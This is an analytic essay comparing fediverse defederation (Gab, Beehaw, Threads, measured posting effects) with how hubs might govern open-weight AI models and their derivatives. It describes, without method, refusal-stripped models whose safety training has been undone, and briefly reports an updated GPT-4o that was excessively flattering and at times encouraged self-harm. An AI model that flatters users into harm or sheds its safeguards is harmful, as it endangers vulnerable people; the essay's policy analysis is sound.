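# Lessons from federated social network governance for open-weight AI models

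## How federated networks and open-weight models are shared

The fediverse is a network of independently run social media servers that exchange posts through a common protocol. Its most popular software is Mastodon, which resembles X; others include PeerTube for video and Lemmy for discussion forums. Anyone can set up a server, often called an "instance". Each has its own administrator, users and rules, and no one runs the whole network. An earlier example is Usenet, a system of message boards that began in 1980 on a network of independent servers. Friedl and Morgan (2024) recount in *Decentralised content moderation* that Usenet had no universal content policy and no body that could have enforced one. Its servers could refuse to pass on material from other servers that carried too much spam or harassment, but this was a crude tool, and Friedl and Morgan count the weakness of such tools among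 the reasons Usenet faded.

Some AI models also circulate without a central authority. A model's weights are the numbers that turn its input into its output, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Some people modify them for abuse. The sites that host and run the modified models each decide how to respond, much as server administrators do with posts. Whether this comparison is useful in practice depends on how posts and models spread.

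### A post and its copies

Most of the fediverse uses a protocol called ActivityPub, which gives every account an inbox and an outbox, each a web address on the account's server. *ActivityPub* (Lemmer-Webber, Tallon and colleagues, 2018), the standard published by the World Wide Web Consortium, illustrates the protocol with two invented users, Alyssa and Ben, whose accounts are on different servers. If Ben wants to follow Alyssa, his server sends a Follow message to her inbox, and her server replies with an Accept and adds Ben to her list of followers. When Alyssa later writes a post for her followers, her app sends it to her outbox. Her server gives the post a unique identifier, wraps it in a Create message, looks up each follower's inbox and delivers the message there. Ben's server will normally store a copy. If Ben shares the post, his server notifies his followers' servers, and copies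 can appear on servers that have never had contact with Alyssa's.

At least two copies now exist, under two administrators, and each administrator controls one of them. According to Mastodon's server documentation, moderation is always local, and an administrator can affect a user of another server only as that user appears on the administrator's own server.

The administrator of Alyssa's server has more powers than other administrators because her account is hosted there. The administrator can delete the post and any attached images. Limiting the account hides it from everyone on that server except its followers, while freezing it locks Alyssa out but leaves her posts in place. Suspending the account is close to deleting it. The profile, posts, uploads and followers disappear from public view, and Mastodon keeps the data for 30 days in case of an appeal before purging it.

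None of this controls what happens on Ben's server. When Alyssa's server deletes a post, it can send out a Delete message, and the standard recommends that Ben's server then remove its copy. But Lemmer-Webber and colleagues note that "nothing in the ActivityPub protocol" can enforce this once the post has left, so deletion depends on Ben's server complying. In a bug report about Hubzilla, another kind of server software, titled *hubzilla won't delete-activity-inbox on server 2 server communication (activitypub w3c compliment)*, a user describes deleting a post on Mastodon and finding it still online on Hubzilla. That is one person's complaint about one program, and most software presumably complies most of the time.

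Ben's administrator can delete the local copy of the post or suspend Alyssa's account as seen from Ben's server, which cuts her off from its users while she carries on everywhere else. If the trouble comes from many accounts on her server, the administrator can act against the server as a whole, at several levels of severity:

- Rejecting media means that Ben's server stops processing images and other files from Alyssa's server, though text still arrives.
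- Limiting hides the other server's posts from everyone who does not already follow their authors. Existing follows carry on, as fedi.tips' *How to block (defederate) a server on Mastodon* explains, and new follows from the limited server need approval.
- Suspending the server is what people in the fediverse call defederation. Ben's server stores nothing more from the other except usernames, and every follow between the two comes to an end.
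- In "limited federation mode" an administrator reverses the default, blocks everyone and connects only to servers on an allowlist.

Defederation is easy to impose but hard to reverse, because lifting the block does not restore the lost follows and users have to find one another again. Even while the block is in place, people on the blocked server can read public posts on the blocking server, unless the blocking server's administrator changes a default setting. In Mastodon's *Moderation Decisions and Appeals*, the staff who run Mastodon's own two servers describe defederation as a measure for cases where the other server is itself the source of the problem.

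No administrator can remove a post from someone else's server. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues in *Moderating the Fediverse* that content exists on the network for as long as somebody is willing to host it. Users can also change servers, and on Mastodon they keep their followers when they do, though not their old posts. An administrator who blocks a server therefore controls what one community sees but does not remove anything from the wider network. The measured effects of cutting off the network Gab show how much such blocking achieves.

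### A model and its descendants

Sharing a model involves more parties. The developer trains a model and uploads its weights to a hub, a site where people publish and download models. Hugging Face is the best-known hub for language models, and Civitai for image models. Anyone can then make a derivative. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples to change its behaviour. An adapter, often called a LoRA, is a small file of extra weights that changes a larger model's behaviour when a user loads the two together. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely, so that it fits on cheaper hardware.

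The site's own records follow the same division. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, an uploader can name the model a derivative comes from, and the site then labels the link as a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized version. These records depend largely on what uploaders choose to declare, so a person with something to hide can leave the field blank.

Mistral Small shows how an open-weight model is released, modified and redistributed. The French company Mistral AI released this general language model, which has 24 billion weights. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, then commissioned a version that would rarely refuse a request. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security firm 10a Labs, traces what followed. The maker of Dolphin, a popular series of models that rarely refuse requests, produced the new version, and Venice says it refuses about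 2.2% of the requests that a "censored" model would refuse. Other people, who had no part in the commission, put 73 repackaged copies on Hugging Face in formats for different kinds of hardware. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* encourages compressed versions in general because they let people without expensive computers use a model.

A person with a laptop can download an open-weight model and run it at home, offline. Many do so through Ollama, a program with its own registry of models, each of which can be installed with a single command. Others can pay an inference provider, which runs the model on its own computers and charges per request. Venice is one such provider, and 10a Labs found 77 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use either Venice's service or the model Venice commissioned.

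If Hugging Face took down the original derivative, the 73 copies would still be there, and so would the copies on people's laptops. 10a Labs's main point is that removing one upstream page takes out one node of a distribution network and leaves the model available. A post is somewhat similar, but Alyssa's server has a record of the inboxes it delivered to and can send them a deletion request, while a hub has no address for the laptops.

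*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran only on its own computers. Outside testers found the updated model excessively flattering and at times encouraging of self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written.

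Image models are shared slightly differently. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) collected 23,947 entries for image models from eight hubs. Each entry's description advertises a use that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. This criterion is broad, so the collection includes a great deal of copyright infringement and ordinary pornography along with the worst material. About 95% of the entries were adapters, which are small files that do nothing by themselves and work on top of a general image model that the hubs do not want to ban.

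Some hubs also copy these files in bulk from other hubs to enlarge their own collections, a practice called mirroring. SeaArt stores mirrored files on its own site, while CivArchive catalogues links to files elsewhere, many of them on Hugging Face. Mirroring is common. Wang and colleagues report that 40.76% of the 23,947 entries they studied were mirrored, but most of these were on CivArchive, which consists entirely of mirrored entries and supplied 8,318 of the total. Without CivArchive, the share across the remaining seven hubs falls to about 9%, though this excludes copies that nobody labelled as copies.

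Inference providers offer models from the same collection. Wang and colleagues matched 3,928 of the entries to models offered by one provider, Runware. They could not learn how often customers used these models because providers do not publish usage figures.

### Three kinds of harmful file

A dangerous derivative is a modified model whose changes make serious harm easier. The term covers very different files, so a hub that treats them all alike will handle some badly. Malicious software in a model file is a separate problem.

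Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. Other models are made to undress or impersonate a particular real person. Such models are built for abuse from the start, and their makers usually state the purpose because otherwise nobody would find them. Wang and colleagues' classifier, which used descriptions and sample images, put 1,105 entries under sexual content involving minors and 935 under the likeness of real people. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports a cruder search, by suggestive keywords, that returned over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face. One of the keywords was "realistic", so the figure is not a count of abusive models, though it shows how easily a searcher can get near such material. Models made for abuse have little legitimate use to protect, so the sensible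 response is to remove them everywhere.

Refusal-stripped general models are a harder case for hubs. Developers train most language models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help attacking a computer network, and a refusal-stripped model has had that training undone. Stripping adds no new knowledge, so the harm the model can do depends on what it had already learned. The same alteration therefore becomes more serious as the underlying models improve, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that open-weight models have been closing the gap with the leading closed ones. But a novelist or a professional security tester may want the same file as a criminal. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications it found built around such models as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Removing the models would affect all of these applications, so a hub might reasonably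 prefer a label or some check on who downloads them.

Some model files carry malware that harms the person who downloads them. Some formats allow a file to run code on the user's computer when it loads, and an attacker can hide malicious code there. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) compares hubs' defences and finds wide differences. Hugging Face scans uploads automatically and marks files with warning badges, OpenMMLab relies on human reviewers, and OpenCSG documents neither scanning nor warnings. None of the hubs compared fully isolates the code that runs while a model loads.

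Which measures can work depends on who wants the file. A warning protects people who don't want to install malware. On a refusal-stripped model, the same warning is closer to an advertisement, and people looking for abuse models will go to another site if the first one turns them away. We can therefore learn little about how well hubs handle refusal-stripped models or abuse models from evidence that they handle malware well.

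### A correspondence to test

The comparison between the two worlds can now take a definite form. The table pairs the parts and adds what each pairing assumes.

| In the fediverse | Among open-weight models | What the pairing assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Model hub | The people who run the site control what it carries |
| Post | Model file | Fewer sites with a copy means less harm |
| Defederation | Refusal to host, link to or run a model | Enough refusals make the model much harder to get |
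| Server rules | Hub policy | Sites agree on the worst cases, if on little else |

This is a hypothesis, and parts of it look strained. Defederation blocks a whole server and all its users, whereas a hub that refuses a model rejects one file and still deals with everyone. A closer match would be a hub that blocked every link to a site like CivArchive. Inference providers also fit awkwardly, because they run the harmful model on the customer's behalf, which no fediverse server does. A provider that stops running the model ends that use of it.

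The last row can already be partly checked. Wang and colleagues compared the published policies of seven hubs (CivArchive has none). By their coding, all seven prohibit or restrict deepfakes of real people, hate and harassment, and intellectual property infringement. Only five have a rule that covers minors in sexual contexts, four cover graphic injury, and one covers medical misinformation. A hub without a specific rule may still act under a general ban on illegal content, so the count probably understates agreement on child abuse. The hubs plainly differ on adult sexual content, as fediverse servers do.

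The largest difference is that fediverse servers are connected to one another and model hubs are not. An administrator who defederates from a server blocks posts that would otherwise keep arriving from it. Hubs have no such connection to cut, because models move between them only when a person or a script downloads a file from one site and uploads or links it on another. Hubs also lack a common protocol for moderation, with no equivalent of the Delete message or of the blocklist file that one Mastodon administrator can export and another import. Wang and colleagues want hubs to build one, starting with shared identifiers for the models they remove.

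## Gab and the measured effects of cutting off a server

Andrew Torba founded Gab in 2016 as a social network with very few rules about speech, and it became popular on the far right. In 2018 a man posted an antisemitic message there shortly before killing 11 people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh. PayPal and the web company GoDaddy then dropped Gab. Google and Apple also barred its app from their stores, Google over hate speech and Apple over pornography. The Independent reported that, by Gab's own count, more than 25 service providers, app stores and payment processors have banned it.

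On 4 July 2019 Gab switched to a modified copy of Mastodon's software, largely so that people could use Gab through phone apps again. Mastodon apps from independent developers can usually log in to any Mastodon server, so Gab's users could use the ones that Apple and Google had already approved. The switch also made Gab a server on the fediverse. According to The Verge's *Mastodon was built to be a kinder, more decentralized version of Twitter* (2019), Gab claimed more than a million accounts, about three times as many as mastodon.social, the server that Mastodon's own developers run. Eugen Rochko, Mastodon's founder, disputed the figure because people had opened those accounts before the move and nobody outside Gab knew how many were still active.

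### A licence open to anyone

Mastodon's developers could not withdraw the software from Gab. Rochko explained in *Gab switches to Mastodon's code* (2019) that Mastodon's free software licence, the AGPLv3, lets anyone use the code as they see fit if they keep the same licence and make their changes public. One user proposed building a ban on Gab into Mastodon so that every server would block it automatically. Rochko told The Verge that this was impossible on a decentralised network: "I don't have the control." The ban would have applied only to servers that installed the update, and any administrator who disagreed could have deleted it from the code.

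The licence did let Mastodon's developers make Gab publish its version of the code, though they could not make Gab stop running it. In March 2021, after a security breach, Gab took its source code offline. It then put up a password-protected archive, which it did not update for seven months while the site kept changing. Mastodon's lawyers sent Gab a letter on 21 October, and Gab updated the archive the same day.

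Beyond that, they could do little more than any other administrator. They blocked Gab from mastodon.social and limited the list of recommended servers on Mastodon's website to those that promise to moderate against racism, sexism, homophobia and transphobia.

### Who blocked Gab

Nobody seems to have published a count of the servers that blocked Gab. Rochko told The Verge that every administrator he dealt with had blocked it. Mastodon wrote in a July 2019 statement that "most servers in the fediverse" had done so, but the version now on its website has only "many".

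The nearest thing to a count of the servers that cut off Gab comes from *Exploring Content Moderation in the Decentralised Web* (Hassan, Raman and colleagues, 2021), which studied servers running Pleroma, a lighter program that exchanges posts with Mastodon. Pleroma servers publish their moderation settings, and the study collected data from 1,298 of them between December 2020 and April 2021. More of these servers had rejected Gab (Pleroma's term for defederation) than any other server. The paper gives no figure for Gab, but the most-rejected Pleroma server had 97 rejections, so Gab must have had at least as many. About a quarter of the servers had switched on the policy that includes rejection, and 73% of those used it to reject at least one server, so the number rejecting Gab could not have been much above 240. Between about 100 and 240 Pleroma servers had therefore rejected Gab, and some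 four in five had not, at least by this route.

That is far short of "most servers", but it doesn't show that Rochko was wrong. Mastodon's administrators may block more readily than Pleroma's, and a few large servers can shield many users. Gab had also left the fediverse by the time Hassan and colleagues collected their data, so anyone who set up a server after Gab left had no reason to block it. Most of the rejections they found were presumably left over from 2019.

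App developers had more direct power over Gab, because it had joined the network for its apps. The Verge found that four of the six major apps listed on Mastodon's homepage blocked Gab in some way: Tusky on Android, and Toot!, Mast and Amaroq on iPhones. Amaroq's developer wanted to comply with Apple's rules, while Mast's acted after requests from users. Fedilab, an Android app, blocked Gab at first, but its developer later lifted the block, arguing that this was a job for administrators. The developer of Subway Tooter, another Android app, doubted that the app stores would punish an app for opening Gab, since anyone could reach it through a web browser. Gab users needed only one working app, so the blocks reduced their choice of apps but did not cut off access, at least on Android.

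### Isolation and survival

The blocks appear to have cut Gab off from most other fediverse users. Rozenshtein reports that more than 99% of Gab's users came to interact only with other Gab users, and that Gab then cut its remaining connections itself. His source is a post on Gab from 27 May 2020, less than eleven months after the switch. In *Decentralized Social Networks vs. The Trolls*, Caelin calls the movement to isolate Gab "largely successful". He interviewed administrators, moderators and people who monitor hate speech, and surveyed 670 fediverse users.

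The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It seems to come from Gab, which was explaining why it was dropping a feature. It also doesn't separate the effect of the blocks from a lack of interest in outsiders, since Gab's users could already talk to one another and many had presumably joined to do so. There is no figure for how many would have talked to outsiders if every server had stayed open.

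There is even less evidence about the people defederation was meant to protect. In the first days after the switch, the administrators of one prominent server told The Verge they had noticed no activity from Gab. Another administrator was getting more reports of people picking fights and harassing users, mostly over transgender issues, but it isn't clear how much of that came from Gab. The same administrator described users accusing someone of coming from Gab after that person made an honest mistake about another person's gender. The main protection doesn't depend on testimony, because defederation keeps Gab's posts out, but Gab users can still open accounts on a server that remains connected.

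Gab kept operating. VICE's *Here's How Big Far Right Social Network Gab Has Actually Gotten* (2019) cites outside estimates that its monthly visitors rose from 330,000 in January 2019 to just under a million in July. Torba claimed 1.8 million for the 30 days to 7 August. Most of that growth came before the move to Mastodon, so neither the move nor the blocks can explain it. *Gabufacturing Dissent* (Thiel and McCain, 2022) instead describes years of slow growth and financial difficulty. Both accounts could be right, since a site can attract curious visitors without gaining many regular users.

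Gab received an influx of users and money in January 2021, more than seven months after it had left the fediverse. Following the attack on the US Capitol that month, Facebook and Twitter had suspended prominent right-wing accounts, and Parler, a rival network, had gone offline. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *New report analyzes dynamics on alt-platform Gab*, which summarizes Thiel and McCain's findings, reports that Gab gained thousands of new subscriptions and donations and possibly millions of dollars, which may have kept the company solvent. Gab was still running in October 2022, when Pew Research Center published a study of it and six similar sites.

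Gab's survival depended on things that fediverse administrators did not control. It had built its own hosting after many companies dropped it, and The Independent contrasts it with Parler, which was crippled when it lost outside services. Gab also gained new users whenever a larger platform expelled people.

An administrator who defederates from a server may want only to protect their own users, or may also hope that the other server will shrink or behave better. Defederating from Gab seems to have protected users on other servers, but Gab did not shrink or behave better. Thiel and McCain still found overtly Nazi content drawing significant engagement on Gab two years after it left the fediverse.

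### Measuring defederation across the network

Gab is a single, unusual case. *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw, 2024) studies defederation across Mastodon and Pleroma servers generally, using data from April 2021 to May 2022, long after Gab had left the network. It examines whether people on both the blocking and the blocked servers posted less after a block, and whether their posts became more or less toxic.

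The researchers started with the servers connected to mastodon.social and followed connections outwards until they had 11,025 servers. A script then collected public posts every day, about 104 million in all, along with the blocklists that servers published. The researchers dated each defederation to the day the blocked server first appeared on the other server's list.

Only 214 of the 7,445 defederations found were usable. Each block had to have a known date, stay in place for at least 92 days, and affect at least one active account that had replied to someone on the other server in the 91 days beforehand. Many defederations cut no such conversation because the two servers have no known history of contact, and administrators can copy blocks of this kind in bulk from shared lists. The final sample had 258 accounts on blocked servers and 150 on blocking servers. The paper's introduction gives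 a figure of 661 accounts, but the analysis uses these 408.

Because the blocks were not random, the researchers had to estimate what the affected accounts would have done without them. They paired each account with one that had not gone through a defederation but was similar in total posts, posts in the 45 days before the block, replies sent, the number of other servers those replies went to, and the number of active accounts on its home server. They dropped accounts that had no good match, which removed 139 of the 397 candidates on blocked servers and 63 of the 213 on blocking servers.

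They then used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time:

effect of the block = (change in affected accounts) − (change in comparison accounts)

If everybody posts less in the summer, for example, that decline appears in both terms and cancels out. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the block, which is reasonable because their paths were similar beforehand.

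| | Accounts on blocked servers | Comparison accounts | Accounts on blocking servers | Comparison accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | 258 | 258 | 150 | 150 |
| Median posts in the week before | 18.5 | 20.5 | 17 | 15 |
| Median posts in the week after | 13 | 20.5 | 13 | 13 |
| Median fall in posts, 13 weeks after against 13 weeks before | 135.5 (21.9%) | 18 (9.5%) | 54.5 (10.7%) | 53.5 (11.1%) |

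The gap opened within a week on the blocked side. The raw medians in the table don't account for other trends, so Colglazier and colleagues also fitted a statistical model. They estimated that posting on the blocked side fell by 21.4% beyond any change in the comparison group (a coefficient of −0.24 on a log scale), with a 95% interval of about 11% to 31%. For a typical account, that is a drop from 24.9 posts a week to 19.6. Over the following three months, the gap neither clearly closed nor clearly widened.

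The study found no measurable effect on accounts on the blocking servers. They posted less after the block, but comparison accounts' posting fell by almost exactly the same amount. This is encouraging for administrators who worry that defederation will drive away their own users.

I would not lean too hard on the contrast between the two sides, however. 

With only 150 accounts, the estimate for the blocking side is imprecise. Its interval runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 7% and overlaps heavily with the interval for the blocked side. The data are consistent with a real difference between the two sides, but also with a modest loss on both.

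The drop in posting on the blocked side has several possible explanations. Some people may have posted less because they had lost readers and friends. Others may have moved to an account on a server that was still connected. The study follows accounts rather than people, so it could not distinguish them from people who stopped posting. Colglazier and colleagues name migration as a question for later research. A quarrel between users of two servers could also have raised activity temporarily and led to the block, in which case posting would have dropped after the quarrel even without defederation. Matching on recent posts reduces this problem but may not remove it.

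The sample also leaves out the servers most like Gab. To separate the effects of different blocks, the study excluded every account that had gone through defederations on more than one day. Other servers block a notorious server over weeks or months, so most of its users would have been excluded. The 21% figure therefore describes what happens when an account loses contact with one server, or with several on a single day, but can still reach the rest of the network. Nobody has a comparable estimate for a server that most of the network blocks.

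### Why toxicity did not change

Colglazier and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective, a Google classifier that estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a post is rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. After a block, the median score on the blocked side fell by 0.005 relative to the comparison accounts. That difference could not be distinguished from chance and would be too small to matter even if it were real. On the blocking side, the difference was zero to three decimal places. The statistical model also showed no change on either side.

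This is roughly what the researchers expected. Mastodon does not tell users when another server blocks theirs, or why, so those who caused a block may never realize they did, and they are unlikely to learn from a block they don't notice.

But an average toxicity score is also a crude measure for this purpose. Hassan and colleagues scored posts from the Pleroma servers that others had rejected, and even the most-rejected ones for which they had scores averaged only 0.13 to 0.27 for toxicity. Of about 1,620 users they could assess on rejected servers, 95.8% did not count as harmful. The test was strict, requiring an average of at least 0.8 across all of a user's posts, and the share falls to 86.4% with a threshold of 0.5. Either way, most people on a blocked server post mostly ordinary things. If a few users cause most of the harm, their behaviour could change a lot without moving the median.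 The classifier may also miss abuse in polite or coded language, and the study had no access to private messages.

Closing a community can have different effects from defederation. Colglazier and colleagues cite earlier research on Reddit, whose staff can shut down any forum on the site. After Reddit banned some hateful communities, their former members used less of those communities' typical language elsewhere on Reddit. When it banned two others, the members regrouped on separate sites, where they were less active but in one case more toxic. Buntain, Innes and colleagues (2023) likewise found that Gab became more toxic after the large platforms' removals of January 2021. Defederation doesn't force anyone to move, which may be one reason it produced neither the improvement nor the backlash.

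### Who needs an audience

Defederation works by cutting a server's users off from an audience. Everyone in Colglazier and colleagues' sample had been talking to people on the other side of the block before it was imposed, and users on the blocked servers posted less afterward. Gab lost little that it depended on when the fediverse blocked it, because it had brought its own audience.

A hub that refuses to host or link to an open-weight model takes potential users away from its maker, which should matter to someone who publishes models for downloads, reputation or money. The refusal makes no difference to a person who already has the file and runs it at home. Gab was in a similar position with Mastodon's software, because it had a copy of the code and could keep running it however many servers blocked it. How many dangerous uses of a model need an audience is a separate question.

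## Beehaw, Threads and the cost of blocking a large server

Most administrators probably lost little by blocking Gab. Few of their users had friends there, and much of what people posted on Gab broke rules that other servers already had. An administrator loses much more by blocking a large server full of ordinary people, even when its moderation is poor.

### Who writes the rules

Each server's operator writes its rules, and some write very few. Mastodon.world, a general server based in the Netherlands, had only one rule, "behave", until late 2022, when a wave of people left Twitter and the server's team quickly drew up a proper set. The operator of mastodon.social reserves the right, in Mastodon's *Community Standards*, to act on posts that break no rule but seem unsuitable for the server. Servers' rules still overlap a good deal. *Labour pains* (Spencer-Smith and Tomaz, 2025), a study based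 on interviews with the people running seven Mastodon servers, notes that many servers ban racism, sexism and inappropriate depictions of children.

Mastodon's developers cannot impose rules on other people's servers, but they do choose which servers to recommend. Their website has a page where newcomers pick a server to join. It used to show a list from an outside service, which included every server that anyone submitted, whatever its code of conduct. Rochko (2019), in *Introducing the Mastodon Server Covenant*, announced a replacement two months before Gab adopted the software. To appear on the page, a server must now commit to four things:

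- active moderation against racism, sexism, homophobia and transphobia
- daily backups
- at least one other person with emergency access to the server
- three months' warning to users before any closure

Mastodon reviews each application by hand and generally turns away brand-new servers. It also won't promote a server that blocks sign-ups from major email providers or that connects only to servers on an allowlist.

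Losing a place on the page is a much milder sanction than defederation. The server keeps its software, its users and all their follows, and loses only the newcomers who would have found it there. That matters to an administrator who wants the server to grow, but it would have meant nothing to Gab, which had its own audience, and it means little to a small community that isn't looking for members.

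The Covenant is also a weak standard for moderation. Mastodon periodically checks whether a server is online and open to sign-ups, but not how well it is moderated. The Covenant has no rule about which other servers to block, so two administrators can both follow it and still disagree about whether to block a third server.

### Beehaw cuts off two larger servers

Beehaw runs on Lemmy, whose users post links and comments in topic forums called communities. For a couple of years it was small and closely moderated. Then, in June 2023, large numbers of people left Reddit over its new charges for third-party apps, and many tried Lemmy. That month Beehaw's four administrators defederated from lemmy.world and sh.itjust.works, two much larger servers where anyone could open an account without approval.

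Beehaw's *On defederation*, a policy page from September 2023, distinguishes servers blocked for tolerating hate speech from servers blocked because Beehaw cannot manage their users with the tools it has. Only these two servers were in the second group. Their open registration made trolling and harassment very easy, and their users took up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. Beehaw also wanted to feel like a safe space, which its administrators thought impossible if tens of thousands of unvetted strangers could join its discussions.

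Beehaw's administrators had to choose between dealing with troublemakers one at a time and cutting off everyone on the two servers, because Lemmy had no setting in between. A Mastodon administrator could have limited the servers instead of suspending them. Beehaw's administrators acknowledged that many of the people they were cutting off had done nothing wrong.

Those people lost some of the busiest forums on Lemmy. Each Lemmy forum is hosted on one server, so the block separated them from the forum itself as well as from the people in it. Lemmy.world had stored copies of old threads, so its users could still read and comment on them, but nobody on Beehaw saw the comments. One person who opened the same thread on both servers found two entirely different conversations. Beehaw's members could no longer see new posts from the two larger servers or talk with their users. Users of any other server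 could still see both sides.

Anyone who wanted to reach people on both sides of the block could open a second account. A determined troll could do the same, though joining Beehaw meant passing its vetting. The block therefore worked mainly by adding effort, as much for well-behaved people as for trolls.

The administrators described the split as temporary. In a follow-up post, they reported a good conversation with the head of sh.itjust.works, who agreed to work with them on better moderation tools. They had also contacted the owner of lemmy.world before the block, but had heard nothing from him since. Reconnecting with either server would have to wait until those tools were ready.

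The tools were slow to come. Within months the administrators wrote that they had lost confidence in Lemmy, whose developers did not seem to treat moderation as a priority. Having fewer users and more moderators had not helped much. They considered switching to an allowlist or moving to other software, and later asked their members in a thread called *How would you feel if Beehaw left the Fediverse?* In 2024 the block on lemmy.world was still in place, and Beehaw's own page counted 393 active users a month. That is hard to call a failure, since Beehaw had never set out to be big. But there is no count of reports or removals from before and after the split, so we don't know how much moderation work it saved.

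### Threads and the pledge to block it

Beehaw blocked two servers after its moderators had struggled with them, but administrators had to decide whether to block Threads before they had any experience of it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched Threads in July 2023 as a rival to Twitter and promised to connect it to the fediverse. Meta began testing the connection that December and opened it to users in March 2024.

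Threads was far larger than the whole fediverse, which had a little over 10 million accounts in the summer of 2024, many of them presumably dormant. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta's Threads app now has half a billion monthly users* that Threads had reached that number by June 2026.

In June 2023, before Threads launched, some administrators began signing an online pledge, known as the Fedi Pact, to block any server that Meta might run.

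Kissane and Kazemi (2024) recorded how other teams debated the issue. They interviewed 16 people from 11 teams that run medium-sized servers, all on Mastodon or a close variant. Nearly every team brought up Threads without being asked.

One team, attached to a nonprofit, consulted its members and found them about evenly divided. Some wanted to wait and see, or to let individuals decide whether to block Threads for themselves. Others wanted the team to block it immediately. The team realized from the replies that this second group included the members most exposed to abuse. Those members would have been harmed if the team had waited for evidence of harm, so it blocked Threads in advance. Many members thanked the team, and a few probably moved to servers that were still connected to Threads.

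The founder of a cooperative server took the opposite view. He thought connecting to Threads would mostly show its users that they could leave, though this depended on Meta letting them move their accounts elsewhere. He also expected some people to use Threads to harass fediverse users, and was ready to defederate if Meta couldn't control them. A third team waited until it knew more, then blocked Threads because of Meta's moderation record, adding that Meta could still earn its trust.

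People on all sides expected some abuse from Threads, and they disagreed mainly about who should bear the risk until they knew how much there would be. A server whose members are often targeted has good reason to block Threads before any abuse occurs. On a general server, where many members have friends on Threads, blocking cuts them off from those friends to prevent a harm that most members may never experience.

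It is hard to say what share of the fediverse blocked Threads. The best figures come from *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which examined 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 published the list of servers they block, and 169 gave reasons. Of those 169, 40 (24%) named Facebook or Meta, which is 11% of the servers with public lists and about 2% of all those examined. The true share that blocked Threads could be well above 2%, because a server can block it without publishing its list or giving a reason. It could also be below 24%, if administrators who feel strongly about Meta are more likely to give their reasons. Blocking Threads was routine enough that fedi.tips uses threads.net as the sample address in its instructions for defederating.

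Threads is still only partly connected to the fediverse. Its users have to switch sharing on, so the half-billion figure doesn't show how many of them a Mastodon user can reach. In 2025 the newsletter Fediverse Report noted that the feature was still unavailable in the EU, and that it was unclear whether or when it would arrive. It is unclear whether that has changed since. Administrators who blocked Threads have probably given up less than they feared, and those who stayed connected have probably received fewer posts from it than they expected.

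### When the largest server is the problem

Threads came from outside the network, so a Mastodon server could block it and stay as well connected as before. But blocking mastodon.social would cut the server off from a large share of Mastodon users. Mastodon.social had about 20% of all registered Mastodon users in February 2024. That June it had about 230,000 monthly active users, while no other fully connected server had more than 25,000.

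Zhang and colleagues interviewed twelve people, nearly all of them Mastodon moderators. Two wanted to block large servers like mastodon.social because they thought those servers were poorly moderated. One ran a server with over 300 active users, and the other helped run one with over 700. Blocking mastodon.social would have cut their members off from a huge number of people.

Because of this imbalance, defederation also puts the least pressure on the largest servers, where weak moderation affects the most people. If a server of 700 people blocks mastodon.social, its members lose contact with roughly 300 times as many people as mastodon.social's users do. The drop in posting that Colglazier and colleagues measured was among people who had lost someone they talked to, and hardly anyone on mastodon.social would be in that position.

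A large group of servers blocking together could change how much each side loses. Each server would still have to accept its own loss before knowing whether enough others would follow, and its members could leave for a server that had not joined the block.

Moderators look for alternatives to a full block. A moderator at the server Wandering Shop told Kissane and Kazemi that when reports about another server pile up, they first write to its administrator, and limit the server only if nothing improves. One cooperative limited a controversial server instead of suspending it. A moderator there, who would not have limited it either, called suspension "the hammer we use for Nazis" and thought it wrong for a server whose users were as mixed as any other group of people.

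### Diplomacy that nobody writes down

All of this is diplomacy, as Kissane and Kazemi put it, because no administrator can make another do anything. The only power the software gives administrators over other servers is the threat of limiting or suspending them.

Kissane and Kazemi found that deciding which servers to block was the least developed part of running a server. Most teams have written rules for their own members, and many publish the list of servers they block, but very few publish their criteria. Several teams did issue statements about Threads, and some revised them as they learned more. For other servers, the reasoning mostly stays in private conversations, although teams said these decisions were among their most stressful.

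Kissane and Kazemi deliberately chose servers with several moderators and relatively thorough documentation. If those teams don't write down when they defederate, the thousands of servers with a single administrator probably don't either.

Unwritten policies also hide real disagreement. Tim Bray, a founder of the cooperative server CoSocial.ca, is enthusiastic about what he calls a "culture of hair-triggered defederation". An administrator at Woof.group prefers to deal with individual people and conflicts, and is content for other servers to have different norms. A user would have quite different experiences on two such servers, but would struggle to find this out before joining.

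In 2025, some administrators defederated from the server Fosstodon because of the politics of one of its moderators. Fediverse Report defended their right to do so, but argued that anyone with a policy of blocking servers on such grounds should state it publicly, because users can suddenly lose touch with their friends for reasons they couldn't have foreseen.

Independent Federated Trust & Safety (IFTAS), a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, offers a template in which a team writes down when it does and doesn't connect to other servers. IFTAS leaves the choice of policy to the team. Its director, Jaz-Michael King, told Kissane and Kazemi that moderators typically have a model of this in their heads but never write it down. From a written policy, other administrators could learn what they had to change to avoid a block, though blocking mastodon.social would be just as disruptive.

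### The hours that moderation takes

Blocking a whole server is attractive partly because removing abusive accounts one by one takes so much work. Mastodon.world hosts the Auschwitz Museum's account, which drew Holocaust deniers and other extremists from across the network. The museum quickly reported abusive accounts to the server's moderators, who removed them. That kept everyone else connected, but it needed people available every day.

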